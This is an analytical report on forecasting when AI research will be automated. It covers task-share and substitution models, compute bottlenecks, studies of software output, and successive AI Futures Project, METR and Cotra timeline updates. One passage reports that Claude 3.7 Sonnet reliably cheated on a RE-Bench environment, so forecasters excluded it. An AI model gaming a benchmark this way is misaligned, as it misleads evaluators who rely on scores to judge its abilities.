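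The measure of progress also has a representativeness problem, because it may not reflect all the abilities of the models that research produces. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the index consists of benchmarks. A company could double its rate of progress on these while improving its models' research judgment no faster than before. If the two kinds of ability mattered equally, the average rate of progress would then be 1.5 times the old one, but nobody knows the right weights here either.

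Current training methods give a reason to expect a difference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Consistent with this, models were weaker on METR's first few judgment tasks than at coding. But models could be worse at judgment and still be improving at it twice as fast as before.

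METR could test whether models' judgment has improved faster since October 2025 by giving models from before and after that date the same judgment tasks and having experts grade the results blind. The grades would need a consistent scale, and the test would need enough older models to establish the earlier trend. If judgment had also improved about twice as fast, METR's estimate would apply to much more of AI research than it does now.

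Time records would help show how much Anthropic could still gain from agents that code better. If its researchers now spend most of their hours choosing experiments and checking agents' work, further gains in coding will save them little time. If they still spend many hours on implementation, the company could accelerate considerably more before agents need better judgment. Time-tracking software of the kind Chan and colleagues propose could distinguish these cases within a few months.

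## How untested tasks limit the speed of research

METR found that Anthropic as a whole improves its models about twice as fast as before, whereas a benchmark score measures performance on one part of the research work. To estimate the speed of research from benchmark scores, a forecaster needs to know each task's share of working time and make an assumption about how the tasks depend on one another.

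### From task shares to overall speed

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and benchmarks test the tasks that fill 50 of them. Agents make those tasks ten times faster, so they now take 5 hours. If the other 50 hours stay the same, the project takes 55 hours and the team works 100 ÷ 55 = 1.8 times as fast. In general, if task i has a share wᵢ of the time and becomes sᵢ times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ Σ(wᵢ ÷ sᵢ)

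Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

| Untested half | Project time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 + 50 = 55 hours | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 5 + 25 = 30 hours | 3.3 times |
| Ten times as fast | 5 + 5 = 10 hours | 10 times |

The benchmark scores could be the same in all three rows. If agents did the tested half instantly and nothing else changed, the team would be only twice as fast. For a suite with weighted coverage c, speeding up the tested tasks can make the team at most 1 ÷ (1 − c) times as fast, which is five times as fast at 80% coverage.

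Staff time also excludes time spent waiting. If the same project includes 50 hours in which everyone waits for a training run, its total time falls from 150 hours to 105, which is only 1.4 times as fast.

### When one task can replace another

The formula assumes that every project needs the same amount of each task, but research is more flexible than that. A team whose coding becomes nearly free can run ten small experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one is most promising. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the tasks go together in fixed proportions, and the higher σ is, the more easily the team can replace slow tasks with fast ones. If the team divides its hours in the most productive way, the speed-up is

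S = (Σ wᵢsᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is the same as the first formula. It is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches a weighted geometric mean. The table shows the case in which the tested half becomes ten times faster and the untested half doesn't change, for which that mean is √10.

| σ | Overall speed-up | Share of time then spent on untested tasks |
|---|---|---|
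| 0 | 1.8 times | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 76% |
| Close to 1 | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 times | 9% |

The choice of σ can matter as much as the benchmark result. If coding was a third of the work and σ = 1, eight times as much code doubles research output. If σ = 0, making coding eight times faster speeds up research by a factor of only 1.4.

In a laboratory, σ is probably different for each pair of tasks, so a single σ for all of AI research averages over very different cases. Running more experiments can replace choosing them well if experiments are cheap and their results are clear. The agents that reduced ten safety failures in AI models worked under those conditions, and they gained nothing from starting with experienced researchers' ideas. But extra code won't keep a computing cluster running, and a company can't try every idea in its largest training run.

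### Weak links and O-rings

Some economists think σ is well below 1 for most production. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links and argues that AI will bring large gains only after it takes over the vast majority of them.

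In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) express this as a production function, Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), where Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. When σ is below 1, the exponent on each Yᵢ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task.

They also estimate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their machines at the historical rate. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines. By analogy, higher scores on tasks that agents already do well should matter less for research speed than the first good scores on a new kind of task.

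The estimate is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses automated in each year. The estimate also covers a whole economy, including a lot of physical work. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the last tasks that limit its speed could be automated much sooner.

The O-ring argument, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, concerns quality instead of quantity. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb multiply the qualities of all the tasks together, so one bad task ruins the whole result. For example, if a hypothetical study has four parts (design, coding, running the experiment and interpretation), each done at 80% of the best possible quality, the study's quality is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If agents do the coding and run the experiment perfectly, it rises to 0.8², or 64%.

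The researcher now also has twice as much time for design and interpretation. If that raises the quality of both to 90%, the study's quality reaches 81%. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Because of it, people may do the untested tasks better even if AI can't help with them. The first formula omits this effect because it holds the untested half fixed.

Like an exposure index, an average benchmark score hides these dependencies, because a very high score in coding can offset a zero in interpreting results. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about the paper, quotes its conclusion that what matters is "not average task exposure but the structure of bottlenecks".

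Tasks can also depend on each other through learning. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models workers who get better at one task by doing related ones. In the model, automating the first few related tasks adds little or no output, because people keep doing them for practice. Automating the rest then adds much more. This supports a researcher's comment in Owen's interviews that writing code helped with later analysis. It also suggests that research could speed up suddenly after a period when better agents seemed to make little difference.

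### Does computing power set the limit?

Even if agents could do every task, they would need computing power for experiments. Some argue that this will limit the speed of research, because machine learning researchers find out what works by trying it. In their view, better planning gets more out of each experiment, but once a company plans its experiments as well as possible, extra researchers add little. New ideas also get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more experiments, while the number of chips stays the same.

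Epoch AI has illustrated the argument with an estimate from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates how fast AI software could improve with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute, giving labour and compute equal weight.

| σ between labour and compute | Maximum speed of software progress |
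|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 | No limit |

These ceilings are lower than the ones the task formula gives for the same σ, because researchers can move their hours to a slow group of tasks, but a company can't turn spare hours into chips. At σ = 0.5, for example, the ceiling is 2 here, compared with 4 for two equal groups of tasks.

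Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible and argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Manufacturing studies cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones.

Davidson's best argument is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This argument could fail if only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs count. But in that case algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and the number of such experiments has fallen. Davidson thinks the true σ is most likely between 0.83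 and 1, which would make compute a serious limit only late in the process. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also concludes that automated research could keep accelerating without more chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute is a good substitute for labour. On this reading, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.58, and compute is not a hard limit.

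They then assumed that what counts is the number of experiments a company can run at frontier scale, which get more expensive as frontier models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without running more frontier experiments would produce no extra progress.

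The data are too weak to decide between the two results. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute throughout, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio varied a lot.

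Researchers' guesses don't narrow the range much. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make progress between 2 and 20 times faster. In Davidson's equation, those answers correspond to σ of about 0.5 and 0.93. That range is wider than the range of σ in the table for which the limit is finite and above 2.

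The interviews show how labour could replace compute. Agents could watch every experiment, stop bad ones early, remove subtle bugs and test more ideas at small scale. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, still calls the evidence on compute mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. If they must, choosing experiments well becomes more valuable, because each bad choice uses up compute that the company can't replace. Agents also need compute to run, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference and experiments as separate bottlenecks. A compute shortage would therefore make the Decide and Design stages, which benchmarks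 test least, more important.

### Two studies of software output

Software development offers some direct evidence on σ, because coding sped up earlier and more than the work around it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and measured output at six stages, from lines of code to finished releases. The tools were autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone.

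| Stage | Output with autocomplete | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The extra releases may not have mattered much to users. By April 2026, about 100,000 new iPhone apps were coming out each month, at least double the rate before agents, yet each month's new apps together attracted no more use than before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them.

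Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. By their figures, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59% if human effort there stayed the same. But they fitted this model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. For agents supervised in real time, the model underpredicts files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds, probably because those agents also help with the later stages. As the tools improve, the bottleneck has been moving to stages closer to the finished product.

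The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It examined a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their accepted code changes within a year. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, and accepted pull requests per engineer had risen slightly more. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The changes also got larger, so staff hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI, and possibly the whole doubling.

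The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Both measured output in pull requests, which was 2.5 times as high in one study and 2.1 times as high in the other. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the work through to release, where most of the gain disappeared, while He and colleagues did not measure what the additional code achieved.

The company also avoided a bottleneck by changing how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

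A company can therefore speed up a slow task by handing it to machines or doing less of it. The steady reversal rate suggests that this did no sudden damage, but that rate includes only faults that somebody noticed and undid. The same changes may be riskier in AI research, because an experiment with a subtle error can look like a success until the company builds a large training run on it, whereas customers soon notice a broken feature.

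### Old time shares understate what remains

As agents speed up some tasks, the others take up more of the working week. In the first example, the team ends up spending 50 of its 55 hours on untested tasks, so their share rises from 50% to 91%. In general, with fixed proportions,

new share of task i = (wᵢ ÷ sᵢ) ÷ Σ(wⱼ ÷ sⱼ)

Suppose the next generation of agents is ten times faster again at the tested tasks. The project would go from 55 hours to 50.5, making it 9% faster. A forecaster who still used the 50–50 split would wrongly predict another 1.8-fold speed-up. Doubling the speed of the untested tasks instead would cut the project from 55 hours to 30.

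If a suite had half of its items on each half of the work, its mismatch would start at 0%, and the first speed-up alone would raise it to 41%.

The untested share grows whenever σ is below 1 and shrinks when σ is above 1, because teams then move towards the tasks that agents do quickly. Repeated records of how researchers spend their time would show which is happening. If coding gets faster and researchers spend less of their week on it, σ is below 1 for that part of their work.

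Agents can also learn to do tasks that previously only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this separately from doing existing tasks more efficiently, assuming that compute for experiments isn't the limit. Suppose that half of the work requires people, whose speed doesn't change. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), more efficient agents can then make research at most twice as fast. This ceiling rises to 4 times if the human-only share falls to a quarter of the original work, and to 20 times if it falls to 5%. The model assumes a σ between 0 and 1, which raises these ceilings but doesn't remove them. At σ = 0.5, for example, they are 4, 16 and 400 times. Research could therefore keep accelerating while some tasks still require people, provided that the share of such tasks falls quickly enough. A suite that tests the same kinds of task every year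 can't measure how quickly that share is falling.

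## Forecasts of automated AI research that start from benchmarks

To predict when AI research will be automated, forecasters have to estimate how soon agents will take over the tasks that benchmarks leave out. In 2025, the best-known forecast started from benchmark scores and adjusted for those tasks. By November 2026, some of the same forecasters were relying mainly on evidence from inside Anthropic, and had moved their predicted dates much earlier within three months because of it.

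### The gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. As part of the research for it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would first have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI agent that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run, with 5% of its compute, in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The definition includes implementing experiments but not coming up with them or setting priorities.

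Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" method first estimates when agents will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts. The best agent at the time scored about 0.6, and a fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

The forecast used only five of the seven RE-Bench environments. It excluded the scaling-law environment because an agent could succeed by luck if it made several attempts and kept the best, and the restricted-architecture environment because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Both reasons are sensible, but the scaling-law environment was the closest of the seven to a real research decision.

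The method then adds time for the gaps between RE-Bench and a coder's job at an AI company. Lifland, Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch each estimated these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column, which is original to this report, matches the gaps to the six stages of Epoch AI's task list.

| Gap | What agents must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Stage |
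|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | Build |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 | Build |
| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Build, some Design |
| Parallel projects | Work on several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Build |
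| Specialization | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Build |
| Cost and speed | All of this at the required price and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | None |
| Other | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Unknown |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** | |

The forecast includes no separate gap for Decide, Run, Analyze or Communicate. The parallel-projects gap mentions training and data-analysis pipelines, but the agent has to write that software, not oversee a training run or interpret the results. The omission follows from the definition of a superhuman coder, so it isn't a mistake in a forecast about coding. But anyone who reads the result as a date for automated research is adding no time for four of the six stages. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median frontier researcher,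 but they didn't require it.

The feedback gap is the one most relevant to work that benchmarks don't test, and estimates of it are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic first reasoned that the gap would take 12 to 24 months to close and that agents would already have closed about half of it by then, leaving 6 to 12 months. The final estimate was only 3 months because the method calculates the median as the square root of the lower bound times the upper bound. Jurkovic's bounds were 0.5 and 18 months, with the lower one set very low in case training on checkable tasks carried over to other work. A lower bound of 2 months would have given a median of 6.

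Jurkovic also compared success rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, models reached their best success rate on messy tasks 15 months after reaching the same rate on tidy ones. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. Both lags are longer than the 3 months in the forecast, although agents that had closed the earlier gaps might find messy work easier.

The simulation assumes that agents speed up research as they improve, so the sums in the table are not calendar time. The simulation gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the model, the forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch's dates are later largely because it allowed much more time for missing feedback, large codebases and unknown problems, for which benchmarks provide the least evidence.

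### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. They started from 15 minutes, the length of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time, and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the required horizon at 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland set it at ten years.

Here, differences between the test suite and real work lengthen the required horizon instead of adding separate gaps. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if measured on a company's real coding tasks against the best people's times. He raised this to ten years for METR's suite, partly because the suite leaves out problems such as poor feedback and partly because METR's participants were slower than a company's own experts. This 20-fold increase equals 4.3 doublings, which take about 19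 months.

The result also depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. These are the times from March 2025, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research:

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
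| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The horizon would then become infinite by December 2028, so requiring a longer horizon to allow for untested work could never push the forecast past that date. Anyone who thinks agents will find some research tasks especially hard therefore has reason to be wary of representing those tasks as a longer horizon.

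In May 2025, Lifland changed the model so that this kind of acceleration became more likely as horizons grew. This and other changes, mainly a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029.

The same sensitivity appears with newer data. Kinniment and colleagues reported a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026, and this illustration assumes that the doubling time stays constant.

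| What automation requires | Time from November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A 200-hour horizon | 10 months |
| A 3,200-hour horizon | 25 months |
| A 200-hour horizon and good decisions about what to scale up | At least 10 months, with no upper limit from the trend |

The second horizon is 16 times longer than the first, which adds four doublings, or about 14 months, so two forecasters can disagree widely about the required horizon and still give dates little more than a year apart. METR's trend doesn't measure how well agents make decisions about scaling. This skill may add no time to the forecast if agents learn it while they are getting better at coding, but if they learn it much later, the trend can't be used to estimate the delay.

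Cotra's forecasts show how quickly the trend itself can surprise people. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

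METR's November measurement of 27 hours looks closer to the first forecast than to the second. But the November tasks were new and harder, so the measurement doesn't show which forecast was right. Cotra had expected that METR might struggle to create similar tasks long enough to measure the best agents.

Cotra also questioned whether very long horizons are necessary. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Even so, her argument is a good reason to doubt Lifland's ten-year requirement.

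Cotra nevertheless put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at only 10%, mainly because she thought AI was still worse than human researchers at research judgment and creativity. Even her faster forecast for coding allowed for a separate delay from work that the time horizon doesn't measure.

The AI Futures Project has since reduced its reliance on horizons. Its 2026 forecasts concern an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had described two "huge weaknesses" of the horizon method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people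 disagree strongly about whether growth in horizons will accelerate.

They preferred to extend the trend in coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028.

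Forecasting from coding uplift avoids the question of whether benchmark tasks resemble coding at an AI company, but the starting figure is hard to establish. Kokotajlo's evidence ranged from METR's trial of developers, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, to a survey of Anthropic staff, which averaged 4. Coding uplift also gives no indication of when agents will choose good experiments.

The August model could also use revenue. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) used a simple version of this idea, extrapolating frontier companies' revenue from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This requires no benchmark, but it is unclear what revenue would correspond to general AI, let alone automated research.

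Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods use the same model and differ only in how they estimate one input, the effective compute that an automated coder needs. An error elsewhere in the model could affect all three dates in the same way.

### A single curve for all research tasks

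METR's Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too sensitive to time horizons. Changing its assumption about how time horizons accelerate could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's alternative, which has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons or any other test result.

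Kwa's model links the automated fraction of research tasks, f, to effective compute, E, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (H ÷ E)^v)

H is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v is how quickly further progress leads to more automation. As E grows, f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on v. Suppose that AI could automate a third of research tasks in January 2026, within Kwa's range of 25–50%. Suppose also that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting growth rates for software (5-fold) and computing power (2.6-fold).

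| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,800-fold | Early 2029 |
| 3 | 7.8 million-fold | Early 2032 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 billion-fold | Second half of 2034 |

The full model lets growth rates change and gives a median of mid-2032. Kwa's range for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2, so uncertainty about this one parameter spreads the rough version's forecast over more than five years.

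Untested tasks affect the result mainly through v. If making scaling decisions and maintaining large clusters are much harder for AI than coding, automation will slow down as it approaches 99%, even if coding scores keep rising. The model doesn't treat research taste separately, so tasks that require it are assumed to lie further along the same smooth curve. Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses and suggests estimating v by counting the things AI automates each year. A fixed version of Epoch AI's task list could provide that count.

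The model also allows people to move to the remaining tasks. At 99% automation, each of these tasks gets 100 times as many people as it would if people were spread across all tasks. But returns diminish so strongly that, with mid-range values, this multiplies research output by only about 2.6. The final 1% can therefore still limit progress, although growth in computing power also raises output in the model.

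Kwa puts little weight on the exact date but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That claim is stronger than the evidence for v, since AI had automated very little research before 2025 and Kwa says the model probably can't be tested on earlier data.

### The November 2026 updates

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with this technology would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

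The main reason for the change was METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that large a speedup from AI by November.

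They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Evidence it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Speed-up as scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise | July or December 2027 |
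| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

METR's and Anthropic's methods depend much less on whether benchmark items resemble research tasks. METR measured the progress of a whole company, and Anthropic based its automation ratings on records of actual work. But METR measured progress with an index of benchmark scores, so benchmarks still determine what counts as faster progress.

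The evidence also comes from Anthropic, where people still make many of the decisions. In August, it rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous, so a forecast of when AI will replace researchers depends on a level of automation that the company had not yet observed.

Lifland and colleagues obtained the fastest date, February 2027, by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median simulation of that group, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. Published trials give little support for this. The best models in *TASTE* did worse than people at choosing between research proposals, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Internal models may be better, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

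Filtering also treats the 1.7-fold figure as correct, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as 1.7, and an investigation reports one 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. After such a report, the chance that the acceleration is real is only 25%. These error rates are invented, and 4% may have been too low, but the example shows why a surprising measurement should make a forecaster question both the model and the measurement. The forecast dates were also later when Lifland and colleagues added a lower acceleration in May, of 1.2, to the filter.

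Cotra reached a similarly early date four days before them by working backwards from METR's result. Progress in AI comes from better software and more training compute. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress and compute growth stayed the same, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times.

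Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling the pace of software progress takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which may raise the requirement to 10 times as much. Cotra argues that the gain could then compound, because better models would speed up the researchers who make the next ones. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

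A tenfold gain in labour would be strong evidence about the untested tasks. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, AI can make researchers ten times as fast only by greatly speeding up at least 90% of their work. Either AI already helps a lot with planning, analysis and coordination, or researchers can substitute extra coding for much of that work, or the tenfold figure is too high.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

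In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the figure is too high. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but it didn't rule out growth in compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI.

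Tadepalli also tests the reported gains in labour by asking what a company would give up to keep them. In Greenblatt's model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than lose frontier AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

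OpenAI's survey is a useful check on the much larger figures from Anthropic's staff, but its question compared new models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. Tadepalli expects the true gain to be higher than the survey implies, but well below seven.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts more of METR's result. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is better at research than he had realized and is improving faster, but he is less sure that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Doubling the pace of progress rules out the view that a compute shortage already prevents large gains from labour, but the shortage could still become serious later.

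Forecasters also disagree about what happens after AI research is automated. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a much broader milestone than automated research. Tadepalli points out that their model treats this as just another milestone of AI research, whereas people with longer timelines usually expect delays from outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in other fields. Someone could therefore expect automated research early and the broader milestone much later. METR's findings don't address this disagreement.

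Forecasts of slow AI progress have a poor recent record, however. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

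In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures in the *AI 2027* scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to 75%. Yet their group estimated in November that AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario. If both results are right, AI is speeding up research more than the scenario predicted for models with these abilities. If the true acceleration is closer to the low end of METR's range, this discrepancy may not exist.
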